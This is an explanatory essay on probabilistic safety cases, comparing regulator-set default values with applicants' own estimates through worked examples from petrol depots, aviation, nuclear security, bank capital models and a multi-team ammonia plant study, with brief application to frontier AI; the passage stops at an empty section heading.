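# Regulator-set default values and applicants' own estimates in probabilistic safety cases

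## What a probabilistic safety case is and who supplies its numbers

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The applicant writes it to seek approval, and a regulator reviews it and decides whether the system may operate. Safety cases are common in nuclear power, aviation and the petrochemical industry. In recent years, researchers and governments have also taken them up for the most capable AI systems, where the applicant is the developer. In a probabilistic safety case, the applicant calculates the risk by multiplying and adding probabilities, and the regulator compares the result with the acceptance threshold, which is the highest calculated risk it will approve. Some of those probabilities are based on long records, but others are little better than guesses, and an applicant who wants approval has a reason to guess low.

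*Safety Cases* (Kelly, 2011) links the method to a series of serious accidents, including those at the Windscale nuclear site, on the Piper Alpha oil platform and on the railway at Clapham. The industries involved already had safety standards, many of them prescriptive codes under which an operator claimed safety by meeting the regulator's requirements. According to Kelly, the industries lacked a thorough examination of safety and an explanation of it to the regulator. The safety case made the applicant responsible for both.

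*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) breaks a safety case into four parts: objectives (such as risk below a stated level), arguments that the system meets them, evidence for the arguments, and a scope (the conditions under which the argument holds). It treats the system as unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise. The British Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* definition sets a similar standard, a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case". Neither definition requires numbers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) holds that a risk model has to estimate how likely and how severe a harm is, and that the safety case draws on those estimates but does not aim to produce them. Disputes about who supplies the numbers therefore concern the inputs to the risk model.

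### The calculation

Such a calculation often begins with an initiating event, the first thing to go wrong. Barriers stand between this event and the harm. An event tree lays out the sequence, splitting at each barrier into one branch where the barrier works and one where it fails. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) pairs the event tree with fault trees. According to its glossary entry *Top event*, each barrier is the starting point of a fault tree, which traces every way that barrier could fail.

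Take a depot that stores petrol. An overfilled tank led to the Buncefield explosion in England in 2005, and depot operators have since submitted calculations of this kind to Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The numbers here are invented. About once in ten years a delivery runs past the tank's intended level, so the initiating event has a frequency of 0.1 per year. The first barrier is an operator who hears the high-level alarm and closes the valve; the applicant puts the chance of failure at 1 in 100. The second is an automatic shutoff with its own sensor, which also fails 1 time in 100. The tank overflows only if both fail:

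0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year, or once in 100,000 years.

Suppose the acceptance threshold is 0.00002 per year, once in 50,000 years. The depot passes, with a factor of two to spare.

The applicant's figure for the operator, 1 in 100, is the weak one, because the night shift may have one person watching several tanks and the alarm may have sounded falsely a dozen times this year. A sceptical reviewer could defend 1 in 10 just as easily.

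| Path after the tank passes its intended level | Operator fails 1 time in 100 | Operator fails 1 time in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator closes the valve | 0.099 per year | 0.09 per year |
| Operator fails, shutoff works | 0.00099 per year | 0.0099 per year |
| Both fail, tank overflows | 0.00001 per year | 0.0001 per year |
| Verdict at a threshold of 0.00002 | Approve | Refuse |

The depot is the same in both columns. With the second figure, the applicant would need a shutoff that fails no more than once in 500 demands (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.00002), a fifth as often as the one on site. Whoever sets the operator's figure therefore also decides whether the company buys new equipment.

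A sensitivity test repeats the calculation with one input changed. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven depot studies for HSE and found that most did not appear to include a sensitivity test. The studies used layer of protection analysis, a simpler method related to the event tree. The multiplication also assumes that the barriers fail independently. If the alarm and the shutoff read the same sensor, a single sensor failure disables both, so 0.01 × 0.01 gives too low a probability that both fail.

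### Where the data run out

The shutoff's failure probability is the easy number to estimate, because a manufacturer with thousands of units in service can divide the number of failures by the number of demands. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies airliners, relies on records of this kind. Its guidance on aircraft systems, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), calls for failure rates from the middle of a component's life, after early defects have shown up and before wear sets in. The FAA concedes that component data are still not typically precise enough for accurate estimates, and it accepts an estimate up to about three times the target when the target probability is very small.

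Human acts are harder to quantify, and regulators disagree about whether to try. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify errors by flight crews. Instead, specialists review whether the crew would recognise the problem and could reasonably be expected to deal with it in time. If so, the analysis in effect gives the crew a success probability of 1, which would be generous without the review. If not, the applicant changes the task or the system. Quantification is more accepted in Britain. In slides from its laboratory, HSE (2016) favours a qualitative analysis of the operator's task alongside an estimation tool such as HEART, which yields an error probability. That probability can matter a great deal, since Chambers and colleagues found that human factors seemed to dominate some of the inputs in every depot study they assessed.

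Some events are too rare for their rates to be measured from records. For a failure that would destroy an airliner, the FAA's threshold is on the order of one in a billion per flight hour. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than three centuries to accumulate a billion hours. Because nobody can observe such a rate before certification, the applicant has to calculate it from the failure rates of parts. For some events even this is impossible. An emergency evacuation, for example, has too many possible causes for anyone to assign it a probability. The FAA therefore exempts some cabin safety equipment from the probabilistic rule and instead requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations.

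New technology has no service history, so the FAA calls for extra caution in the analysis or the design, which can be relaxed once there is data from service. AI systems are an extreme case. Touzet and colleagues point to the lack of historical data and to the fact that developers fit these systems to data instead of designing them part by part. An applicant might have to estimate uplift, the factor by which access to an AI system raises an attacker's chance of success. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) estimates uplift with a model it describes as a toy with "highly uncertain parameters". There is even less data on loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot stop or reverse.

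### Ways for a regulator to fix a number

A regulator who distrusts the applicant's estimate of 1 in 100 can dispute it in review or use one of several methods to settle the matter in advance. The names of these methods vary between industries, and careless use of risk terms causes confusion. For example, the NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* notes that some practitioners take "internal events" to include fires and floods inside the plant, while others do not.

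| Term | What the regulator fixes | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance threshold | The highest calculated risk it will approve | Applies to the result; everything below shapes the calculation or its starting point |
| Default value | A published number for a factor, which holds unless the applicant justifies another | The applicant can replace it |
| Stipulated value | A number for a factor that the applicant may not replace | Evidence from the applicant cannot move it |
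| Limit on claims | The lowest failure probability it will credit, whatever the evidence | The applicant still supplies the number, down to a floor |
| Conditional assessment | The assumption that an event happens (probability 1), so that only what follows is in question | Nobody estimates how likely the event is |
| Reference adversary | The numbers, skills and tools of an attacker the applicant must defend against | A description takes the place of a probability |
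| Prescribed calculation model | Which factors enter and how they combine | The inputs may stay with the applicant |

A departure is when an applicant replaces a default value with its own estimate, under a stated standard of evidence. In aviation, for example, the FAA publishes probabilities for weather and similar conditions, which applicants may use without further justification or replace with figures supported by valid data.

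A default is easy to confuse with a limit on claims, because a regulator could set the same figure as either. Suppose the regulator sets 1 in 20 for the operator at the depot. If that figure is a default, an applicant with good evidence for 1 in 100 can use 1 in 100 instead. If it is a limit, the applicant must still use 1 in 20, so the calculation becomes 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00005 and the depot's safety case fails. An applicant whose own estimate is 1 in 10 must keep that estimate under a limit, but under a default it might quietly adopt the more favourable 1 in 20, unless the rules forbid that. The FAA, for example, applies a limit by refusing, with narrow exceptions, to accept that a catastrophe arising from a single failure is extremely improbable, however reliable the part.

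In a conditional assessment that assumes the operator fails, the depot's figure is 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year, fifty times the ordinary threshold. Requiring that figure to meet the ordinary threshold would give the operator no credit. A regulator who only wants to know whether the shutoff is good enough therefore needs a second, looser threshold for the conditional result. The FAA has one for certain pairs of failures. It assumes that a hidden failure is already present and asks that the remaining risk be on the order of one in 100,000 per flight hour, compared with one in a billion for the two failures together.

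Attackers have no failure rate, but a safety case can use a reference adversary instead. The best-known example is the NRC's *Design-basis threat (DBT)*, which describes the type, composition and capabilities of an adversary. Certain nuclear sites must defend against that adversary "with high assurance" (NRC, 2007), and the operator does not have to estimate the likelihood of an attack. The NRC uses intelligence to set the description and keeps most of its threat analysis from the public, so outsiders have little to check it against.

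Aviation's closest example of a prescribed calculation model is voluntary. The FAA sets out four steps for getting from an average flight to an average probability per flight hour, but it will consider other methods. A binding version at the depot would require every applicant to multiply the same three factors. This would prevent an applicant from adding an optimistic fourth barrier, but it would not settle the argument over the 1 in 100 figure.

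### Fixing an input is different from fixing the threshold

At a single depot, raising the operator's failure probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 multiplies the calculated risk by ten, so it leads to the same refusal as dividing the threshold by ten. The two methods give different results at the next depot, where the company has replaced the operator with a second, independent automatic shutoff that fails 1 time in 100. The calculated risk there is 0.00001. That depot passes if the regulator has fixed the operator's figure, because the calculation no longer includes an operator, but it fails if the regulator has lowered the threshold. A fixed input therefore gives applicants a reason to choose designs that avoid the doubtful factor, while a lower threshold applies to every design.

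Default values and acceptance thresholds are also open to different kinds of objection. Better data could show that the regulator is wrong about whether operators miss alarms 1 time in 10, but how much risk of an overflow the public should bear is a judgment about what is tolerable. In practice, a threshold can also depend on a factual estimate. The FAA traces its one-in-a-billion figure to British work on Concorde in the 1960s. The British authority took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems, which gave one per ten million. It then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred ways for its systems to fail catastrophically, and divided by a hundred. The threshold still depends on that estimate. If an aircraft had three hundred such failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, their combined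 rate would be three times the original one per ten million flight hours.

### Which way caution points

A best estimate is a value meant to be as accurate as possible, with no deliberate margin. A conservative value is chosen so that an error is more likely to overstate the final risk than to understate it. A conservative value for the chance that the operator fails is therefore high, but if the calculation instead uses the chance that the operator responds in time, a conservative value is low. It is easy to err in the wrong direction when a factor's effect on the final risk is less obvious.

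Flight length is one of these. The FAA expresses risk per flight hour, so converting a probability per flight can mean dividing it by the flight's length. Suppose a failure matters only at landing and has a one in 100 million chance of happening on each flight. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, that is one in a billion per hour, which meets the threshold, but on a one-hour flight it is ten times too high. Assuming a long flight would make the risk look lower, so the FAA has applicants divide such a probability by one hour, however long the flight. Flight length has the opposite effect when two components do harm only if both fail on the same flight. The chance of each failing grows roughly in proportion to the hours flown, so the chance of both failing grows roughly with the square of the hours, and the risk per hour still rises with flight length. Assuming a long flight is conservative in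 this case, so no single flight length is conservative for both kinds of failure.

Conservative figures can also cost companies money. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* warns that overly conservative evaluations can end up "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. At the depot, if operators really fail only 1 time in 100, the conservative figure makes the company pay for a better shutoff than the threshold requires.

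Each factor in the calculation needs a rule for who supplies the number and whether the other side can contest it. The depot's owner has the test records for the shutoff, and a regulator can ask to see them. Overrun deliveries are on file too, although ten years of records would contain only about one. Neither side has much evidence on how reliable the operator is. The owner knows the shifts and the alarm, while the regulator has seen what other depots claim and does not profit from approval. If the owner supplies the figure, the two sides have to argue about it in every application. If the regulator sets a default of 1 in 10, the owner has to bring evidence for anything better. If the regulator stipulates 1 in 10, there is no more argument, but a depot that needs a better figure is rejected even if its operators really achieve it.

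## Deciding which factors the regulator should fix

If a regulator fixed every factor, whether by a default or a stipulated value, it would in effect be writing the safety case itself. But if it fixed none, the owner of the petrol depot would choose the figure for its own operator. The regulator therefore needs a reason for each factor it fixes.

### The case for fixing a factor

Once there is an acceptance threshold, applicants have an interest in low estimates, because a lower estimate for any factor brings approval closer. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, warn that companies can exploit the subjectivity of risk estimation to get the results they want, with "an added veneer of plausibility". Evidence from banking gives this some support. Investment Executive reported that the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation,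 found that some estimates in banks' credit risk models lacked empirical support.

An applicant's self-interest justifies fixing a number only if the regulator also cannot check the applicant's figure. The maker of the depot's shutoff would also like a low failure rate, but the regulator can ask for the test records and count the failures. Even where checking is possible, it can take a lot of work. Koessler and colleagues expect that a regulator would have to go through companies' risk estimates case by case, and might have to produce its own. If it does, it is already doing the estimating, and repeating it for each application.

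Checking cannot settle every disagreement. In 1994 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assesses air pollutants. Its discussion, in the National Academies' *Strategies for Improving Risk Assessment*, distinguishes uncertainty about a quantity, such as a factory's emissions, from uncertainty about which scientific model is correct. For example, a chemical may cause cancer in animals at high doses, but nobody knows whether it is harmless at some lower dose. The high-dose results may fit either theory, yet the two theories predict very different risks at the doses people encounter. An applicant who picks the more favourable theory has not falsified anything, and the regulator cannot ask for a record that would show which theory is correct.

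The third premise is that the factor is the same for every applicant. If two banks lend to the same company, its chance of defaulting next year is the same for both. If one bank estimates that chance at 0.1% and the other at 0.5%, at least one of them is wrong, and the more optimistic bank may hold less capital against the loan. The Basel Committee's *Reducing variation in credit risk-weighted assets* (2016) proposed limits on banks' own models partly to address "excessive variability" in capital requirements. One change, according to JD Supra, would have stopped banks from using the most flexible approach for companies in groups with annual revenues above €200 million.

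A common value also limits the regulator's own discretion. The National Academies committee worried that without uniform guidelines, an agency might choose its model for each substance based on whether regulating it seemed politically feasible.

The last premise is that the regulator may have better information than the applicant. Koessler and colleagues write that AI companies know what their systems can do and how people use them, while governments hold intelligence on society's vulnerabilities and on the number, abilities and motives of malicious actors. An AI developer would mostly be guessing if it had to estimate how many groups are trying to build a biological weapon.

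The applicant's interest in the result and the difficulty of checking its figure are reasons to distrust that figure, but they do not make the regulator's figure any better. The regulator's figure is better only if the factor is similar enough across applicants for one value to fit them all, and the regulator knows at least as much about the factor as they do.

### Defaults as a limit on delegated judgment

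An applicant who chooses a value for an uncertain number makes a judgment on the regulator's behalf. *Default and Inference Options* (Wilson 1998), a discussion paper from Resources for the Future, examines the delegation of such judgments inside government. Congress and the heads of agencies cannot make every decision, so they leave the frequent ones to career scientists. These scientists may decide differently from how their superiors would have, which can lose the agency public support, and their superiors cannot easily dismiss them. Spending limits can control a junior manager who buys supplies but not how a toxicologist interprets a study. Wilson suggests that default options, which include rules of method as well as numbers, can control such judgments by restricting what the staff may assume.

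His main example is the approval of food additives by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which made more than a hundred such decisions a year. The analyst takes the reliable animal test in which harm appeared at the lowest dose, finds the highest dose in that test with no observed harm, and divides it by 100 to get the acceptable daily intake. The analyst then compares this limit with the intake of a heavy consumer, at the 90th percentile of the population. If the harmless dose were 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the acceptable intake would be 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, and an additive would pass if heavy consumers ate 0.3. Deciding which tests are reliable takes expert judgment, but the analyst normally cannot choose the divisor or the percentile.

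Wilson argues that defaults like these have to be "hard". If analysts could replace 100 with 30 whenever a study seemed to justify it, the default would no longer limit their discretion. He therefore asks for a strong body of evidence, and assurance that the alternative still serves the policy, before anyone departs from a default. He also accepts that a default may be deliberately biased in one direction.

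He contrasts defaults with what he calls inference options. An inference option is a best estimate that scientists use to fill a gap in the data. They revise it with whatever they learn about the case, weighting each piece of evidence by its reliability. Suppose the starting figure for the depot's operator is 1 in 50 and there is modest local evidence for 1 in 100. An analyst who treats 1 in 50 as an inference option would end up between the two figures, while one who treats it as a hard default would stay at 1 in 50 until the evidence met the required standard.

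Wilson recommends hard defaults only for decisions that come up often, have a small number of predetermined outcomes (usually two) and leave no conflict of values for the decision maker to resolve. A probabilistic safety case usually meets the last two conditions, because the regulator either approves or refuses and has already set the threshold. Applications arrive much more often in some fields than in others. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of the most capable AI models, expects the pool of models to be small, so defaults would save less work there than they do for food additives. Wilson also rules out biased defaults where the result is used in a cost-benefit calculation, since they would distort the comparison.

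The theory has had little testing. Wilson presents his claim about delegation as a postulate that some observations support. The claim also concerns civil servants, whose judgment may differ from their superiors' but who do not profit from an approval. Because an applicant does profit, the case for limiting its discretion is stronger than the case for limiting a civil servant's.

### What defaults are meant to achieve

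The National Academies committee thought EPA had acted reasonably in issuing defaults but wanted it to have principles for choosing them. It listed six aims to take into account:

- protecting public health
- ensuring scientific validity
- minimising serious errors in estimating risks
- maximising incentives for research
- creating an orderly and predictable process
- fostering openness and trustworthiness

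Protecting health can conflict with minimising errors. Suppose the evidence on the depot's operator is equally consistent with a failure probability of 1 in 10 and one of 1 in 100. A default of 1 in 10 will not understate the risk, but it overstates it tenfold if the truth is 1 in 100. A default of about 1 in 32 has the smallest worst-case error, measured as a ratio, and is wrong by a factor of about 3.2 whichever figure is true. But if operators fail 1 time in 10, it makes the depot look about three times safer than it is.

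The committee also noted that the most open process might not produce the most scientifically valid result. Its members could not agree on how cautious defaults should be, and many thought that people chosen to represent the public should decide.

### Objections to fixing a value

GlobalCapital's *Basel isn’t trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone* doubted that the Basel proposal's committee, writing universal rules, would be better placed than local supervisors. It pointed out that supervisors already reject models they do not believe, and learn about a bank's assumptions by doing so. This is a good objection where the supervisor can test the model. It is less convincing for loans to very large companies, which default so seldom that any one bank has few cases to learn from. Supervisors were also already reviewing these models when the Basel Committee found considerable variation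 between banks, although some of it may have reflected real differences between their loans. The objection is a reason to compare what the regulator and the applicant know about each factor, and to let the applicant estimate the factors it knows more about.

Another objection is that a fixed value ignores what the applicant knows about its own system. In *Banks to ramp up credit risk if Basel scraps internal models*, trade associations warned that the proposal would push banks towards less creditworthy borrowers. If two loans require the same capital, the riskier one is more attractive because it pays more interest. The associations represent banks and so had a stake in the outcome, but the mechanism is plausible and also applies to the depot. If the regulator stipulates 1 in 10 for the operator, an owner who puts a second person on the night shift gets no credit for it and has less reason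 to pay the extra wages. Letting the owner depart from the default reduces the problem, because the owner can then show that two people miss fewer alarms than one. The problem shrinks further if the regulator doesn't fix values for the system's design.

Fixed values can also discourage research. An owner who can never use a better figure has no reason, as far as approval goes, to record how operators respond to alarms. A cautious default that the owner can replace encourages research, because good data could save the owner the cost of a new shutoff. Under the FAA's guidance, for example, good service data on a novel system can let a manufacturer check the system less often. A lenient default is much worse for research, because an applicant who suspects that its own figure is higher than the default will prefer not to measure it.

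Even a cautious default may not lead applicants to research a factor they all share. A study of the weather or of terrorist groups helps every competitor equally, so each company would rather someone else paid for it. If the regulator fixes such a factor, it will probably have to fund the research too.

Publishing a default value can also make a factor seem better understood than it is. The National Academies committee thought it might be undesirable to reduce a risk with important model uncertainties to a single number, or even to a range. It suggested keeping the default in the main calculation and telling the decision maker how plausible but unproven alternatives would change the result. EPA would calculate a chemical's risk on the assumption that no dose is harmless, and report separately what the risk would be if a harmless dose existed. An applicant's own estimate can give the same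 false impression, and fewer people read the document it appears in, whereas a regulator that publishes a default at least has to state its assumption in public.

### Whether some probabilities should be stated at all

A more radical objection is that for some events neither side should supply a probability. A citizens' group sued the NRC for refusing to consider the risk of sabotage at the Limerick nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*, the court upheld the refusal, finding that the NRC had reasonably concluded that current techniques could not measure the risk meaningfully. The NRC's 1986 safety goals for reactors also leave out sabotage. The National Academies committee had similar doubts about asking scientists for subjective probabilities, which it called "difficult and essentially untried in a regulatory context".

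*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024) responds to a broader form of the objection, that policymakers should ignore catastrophic risks from AI because nobody can quantify them. Tokson, a law professor, attributes this view to AI Snake Oil. He replies that governments already act on risks they can only roughly estimate, such as pandemics and climate change. He adds that most scenarios of human extinction break down into parts with relevant precedents: the development of extremely capable AI, a failure to align it with human goals, and the extinction of a displaced species. An analyst can estimate the probability of each part and multiply the estimates.

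Multiplying the three estimates is the weaker part of his reply, because if each could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, their product could be wrong by a factor of 125. His point about governments acting under uncertainty is stronger, but it supports regulating without a reliable number rather than publishing an unreliable one.

Even so, declining to state a probability has a numerical effect. If a calculation multiplies the chance of an attack by the chance that the defences fail, omitting the first factor is the same as setting it to 1. If a calculation adds up the risks from different scenarios, omitting the attack scenario is the same as setting its probability to 0. The NRC's safety goals omit attacks in this second way, and the NRC addresses them separately through its design-basis threat, which describes the attacker. A regulator that declines to give a probability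 should say whether it intends 1 or 0, and if it intends 0, it needs another requirement to deal with the attack.

### Five tests for a factor

The arguments on both sides come down to five questions about a factor:

1. **Is it outside the applicant's design?** If the applicant can improve the factor, fixing its value removes some of the reward for doing so.
2. **Is it common to all applicants?** If it differs widely between them, a single value will be wrong for most.
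3. **Is it uncheckable if the applicant supplies it?** If the regulator can inspect the evidence, it can correct a biased figure without replacing it in advance.
4. **Is it better known to government?** If not, the regulator may be replacing an informed guess with an uninformed one.
5. **Is it decisive for the result?** If no plausible value would change the verdict, fixing the factor achieves little.

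The second question concerns applicants in a single approval process, whereas Wilson's example involves two processes with different defaults. The FDA used the 90th percentile of consumption for food additives and the EPA used the 99th for pesticide residues, although both used the same standard method to estimate what people eat. Wilson thinks the difference is defensible because additives are useful in food and residues are not, but he found no sign that the agencies had chosen it deliberately.

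A sensitivity test shows whether uncertainty about a factor could change the decision. At the depot, raising the operator's failure probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 changed the decision from approval to refusal. Suppose the frequency of overrun deliveries, estimated at 0.1 per year, could credibly be as high as 0.15. With the other figures unchanged, the higher value raises the risk from 0.00001 to 0.000015 per year. This is still below the threshold of 0.00002, so the regulator can let the owner estimate the delivery frequency.

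| | Valve failure rate | Weather | Pilot's error | Saboteur's attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the applicant's design? | No, the applicant chooses the valve | Yes | Partly, because cockpit design affects it | Mostly, though strong defences may deter |
| Common to all applicants? | No, it varies with the make and its maintenance | Yes, for similar routes | Partly | Largely, though some targets attract more attempts |
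| Uncheckable if the applicant supplies it? | No, there are test and service records | No, there are weather records | Largely | Yes |
| Better known to government? | No | Often, or equally well known | No | Yes, through intelligence |
| Decisive for the result? | Often | Sometimes | Often | Usually |
| Who should settle it | Applicant, with evidence | Regulator, by a default | Applicant and regulator, by reviewing the task | Regulator |
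| Existing practice | FAA has the applicant justify its data | FAA publishes accepted probabilities | FAA does not quantify it | NRC specifies the attacker |

The answers do not add up to a score. Weather probabilities can be checked, so distrust of the applicant is a weak reason to fix them. The FAA's list of accepted probabilities mainly saves every manufacturer from compiling the same statistics, which is why the FAA can let applicants substitute valid data of their own. Where an aircraft's design already covers a condition, such as flying on instruments in poor visibility, the FAA usually wants applicants to assume a probability of 1. For the few items on its list that have no accepted statistics, the applicant may propose a figure.

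The case for fixing the pilot's error rate is mixed because the rate depends partly on the machine. A single fixed rate would give the same credit to a clear warning light as to a confusing one. Under the FAA's approach, the applicant consults pilots, engineers and human factors specialists about the particular warning and task, so a manufacturer still benefits from improving them.

The saboteur's attempt comes closest to passing all five tests, yet the government may have no probability for it that it would be willing to defend. The tests are for deciding who should settle a factor, not whether to settle it with a probability, a description of an attacker, or an assumption that the attack happens.

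### Alternatives to a default

A regulator that distrusts an applicant's estimate can change who makes the estimate instead of setting a default. Koessler and colleagues suggest requiring companies to use more assessors, with more varied backgrounds and from outside the company. An outside assessor can examine the particular system, so the estimate can reflect details that a default ignores. However, this does not give the assessor access to government intelligence, and two assessors may still give different values for a factor that is the same everywhere. An applicant that chooses and pays the assessor can also look for one who tends to give low figures, so the regulator would need to appoint or at least approve the assessor.

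Koessler and colleagues also propose splitting a risk into events and giving each to a different assessor. For a biological attack, one assessor would estimate the chance that the attacker comes up with a plan, another the chance that the attacker acquires the pathogen, and others the chances of the later steps up to release. An assessor who sees only one step would find it harder to steer the final result.

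The split creates a difficulty because each assessor has to assume that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose 10 of 100 attackers are skilled and have a 50% chance of passing each of two steps, while the other 90 have a 1% chance at each. The average chance of passing each step is 5.9%, and multiplying the two averages gives about 0.35%. The true chance that a randomly chosen attacker passes both is about 2.5%, or about seven times as high, because most of those who reach the second step are skilled. An assessor who estimates the second step for an average attacker will therefore make the system look much safer than it is.

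An expert panel run by the regulator suits factors that all applicants share. The regulator can choose the members, show them classified material and use their answer in every application. Once the regulator publishes that answer, it is in effect a default, so panels and defaults work well together. A panel convened for a single application could take account of the particular system, but it would cost more per decision. Either panel's figures would be expert judgments, which Koessler and colleagues regard as less reliable than data from past incidents. The National Academies committee expected substantial disagreement over subjective probabilities, especially where their basis was unclear.

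The regulator can also prescribe how the applicant must make its estimate. For fuel tank flammability, US aircraft rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) require a Monte Carlo analysis, which simulates many flights with conditions drawn at random. The rules set a minimum number of flights and the distribution for the overnight drop in outside temperature, a bell curve with a mean of 12°F and a standard deviation of 6°F. The applicant uses the prescribed method and weather conditions to calculate the result for its own tank.

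Prescribing a method gives applicants less room to choose a favourable one, but they can still skew any inputs that the rules leave open. For this reason, the Basel proposal would have added a floor under some of the banks' results. GlobalCapital complained that a high enough floor could cripple the use of models. *Certified Safe* has a more flexible arrangement for AI, in which the regulator lists the requirements for deployment and the applicant plans experiments to meet each one. This is practical where there are few applicants, because the regulator and applicant have to negotiate a plan for every model.

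A regulator can sometimes make an uncheckable factor checkable by requiring a particular procedure. The depot's regulator could demand unannounced alarm drills, with an inspector present, and a standard formula for converting the results into a failure probability. If the operators missed 1 alarm in 100, they would have less than a 5% chance of completing 300 independent drills without a miss, so a clean record would be good evidence that they miss no more than 1 in 100. The drills would have to resemble an ordinary night shift, since operators who expect to be tested are likely to pay more attention.

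## What happens when applicants supply the numbers

An applicant's estimate can be too low because competent analysts disagree about the risk, or because the applicant gains from a low figure. Common data and definitions should reduce honest disagreement, but they do less to stop an applicant that wants a low figure and can reach one within the rules. Most of the evidence on honest disagreement comes from a chemical plant, and most of the evidence on self-interest comes from banks.

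### Seven analyses of one ammonia plant

Between 1998 and 2001, seven teams from research institutes, a university, a consultancy and HSE analysed the same ammonia storage plant in a European project called ASSURANCE. None was seeking approval for the plant, and all had the same documents, site visit and answers from the plant's staff. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, compared the results.

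Six of the seven teams calculated how often each of eleven accidents would happen, and the seventh only counted the barriers that would have to fail. Estimates differed most for the arm that connects a delivery truck to the plant. One team expected it to break or come loose about once in 270 years, and another about once in 7 million years.

A 10-inch pipe shows how such gaps arise. One team counted 100 metres of pipe, in use for 20 hours a year. Another counted 900 metres, in use all year. Their failure rates per metre differed only by a factor of two, but the results were thousands of times apart:

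100 × 0.0000001 × 20/8,760 ≈ 0.00000002 per year

900 × 0.0000002 × 1 ≈ 0.0002 per year

The teams then recalculated with shared assumptions. Each pipe was 10 metres long, the main pipes ran for 8,000 hours a year, and every team used the same number of deliveries.

| Failure | First estimates, per million years | Highest ÷ lowest | With common assumptions | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
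| 10-inch pipe breaks | 0.02 to 400 | 20,000 | 0.8 to 4.6 | 6 |
| Pressurised tank ruptures | 0.5 to 13 | 26 | 0.4 to 13 | 33 |
| Ship's unloading arm fails | 4.1 to 5,800 | 1,400 | 13 to 8,000 | 600 |
| Truck's unloading arm fails | 0.15 to 3,700 | 25,000 | 0.15 to 2,100 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 0.0015 to 0.23 | 150 | 0.0015 to 4.7 | 3,100 |

Once the teams agreed on the facts of the plant, their disagreement about the pipe almost disappeared, but their disagreement about the unloading arms shrank little. In the figures Lauridsen and colleagues report, the estimates for the ship's arm still differed by a factor of 600, and those for the truck's tank moved further apart because one team's figure rose more than six-hundredfold. Their summary is more favorable, describing the remaining spread as basically one to two orders of magnitude (a factor of 10 to 100), with the truck's arm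 as the only exception.

The high estimate for the truck's arm came from a team that split the failure into four causes: a mechanical break, a truck that moves by accident, a defective flange and a badly connected one. General failure data existed only for the first. The team had to guess how likely the other three were, and those guesses made up most of the total. Without that team's estimate, the highest would be about 40 times the lowest. But a regulator should hesitate to discard the estimate as an outlier, because its high value came from including causes for which nobody had statistics.

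The teams also disagreed about what would happen after a failure. Some took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that its whole contents escaped into the air at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one assumed a hole covering 40% of the roof. Estimates of the share of ammonia that would evaporate after a spill from a ship ranged from 8% to 60%.

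These differences carried through to the final risk estimates. Planners can draw a line around a plant at the distance where someone who stayed there permanently would have a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in an accident. In the original analyses, one team put this line an average of 125 metres from the plant and another put it at 1,310 metres, which encloses about 110 times the area. For a chance of 1 in a million, the Dutch criterion for new plants, the range was narrower, at 820 to 1,676 metres. All the teams that calculated the risk of accidents with many deaths found that the plant exceeded the Dutch limit. However, the project had invented an unusually dense population around the site, which put the risk well above the limit. If the risk had been closer to the limit, the verdict could have depended on which team did the analysis.

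A regulator could not have detected the problem from one team's error range. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise on the reliability of systems, in which each team's stated range was significantly narrower than the spread between teams. The ASSURANCE teams largely agreed on which accidents were the most and least likely. That agreement helps an operator decide what to fix first, but judging a risk against an acceptance threshold requires knowing its level.

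An applicant could exploit a spread like this without anyone lying, by hiring the analysts whose methods tend to give low results.

### What published failure frequencies cure

Dutch and British authorities publish failure frequencies for common equipment, so analysts don't have to choose between databases. The ASSURANCE teams listed both the Dutch "Purple Book" of 1999 and HSE's failure rate database, FRED, among their sources. The Netherlands has since also prescribed the calculation program.

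A published frequency removes disagreement about the rate for a given type of equipment, but someone still has to decide which type the applicant has. Two ASSURANCE teams took their frequencies for the refrigerated tank from the same source, yet one was 50 times the other. The first team had treated the tank as one with a protective outer shell, and the second as a full containment tank, which has a much lower failure rate. Unlike these teams, an applicant would have a stake in the answer and a reason to choose the second description, so the regulator has to define the categories as carefully as it sets the numbers.

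Requiring applicants to use a particular program stops them from choosing a favourable model of how a gas cloud spreads, but Lauridsen and colleagues note that different analysts using the same program have often produced significantly different results. The analyst still has to decide how long a leak lasts before someone closes a valve, or how full the tank is. Lauridsen and colleagues recommend that analysts report such assumptions clearly so that the authority can trace them, but concede that reporting all of them is difficult.

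Estimates can also agree without being accurate. The ASSURANCE project compared the teams with each other because nobody knew the true failure rates. If all six had used one published figure for the truck's arm, their estimates for it would have agreed, but the figure might still have been wrong by a factor of 100. General figures can also fail to reflect an operator's good work. Two of the teams relied only on general data and gave the plant no credit for its safety measures.

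### When a low estimate saves money

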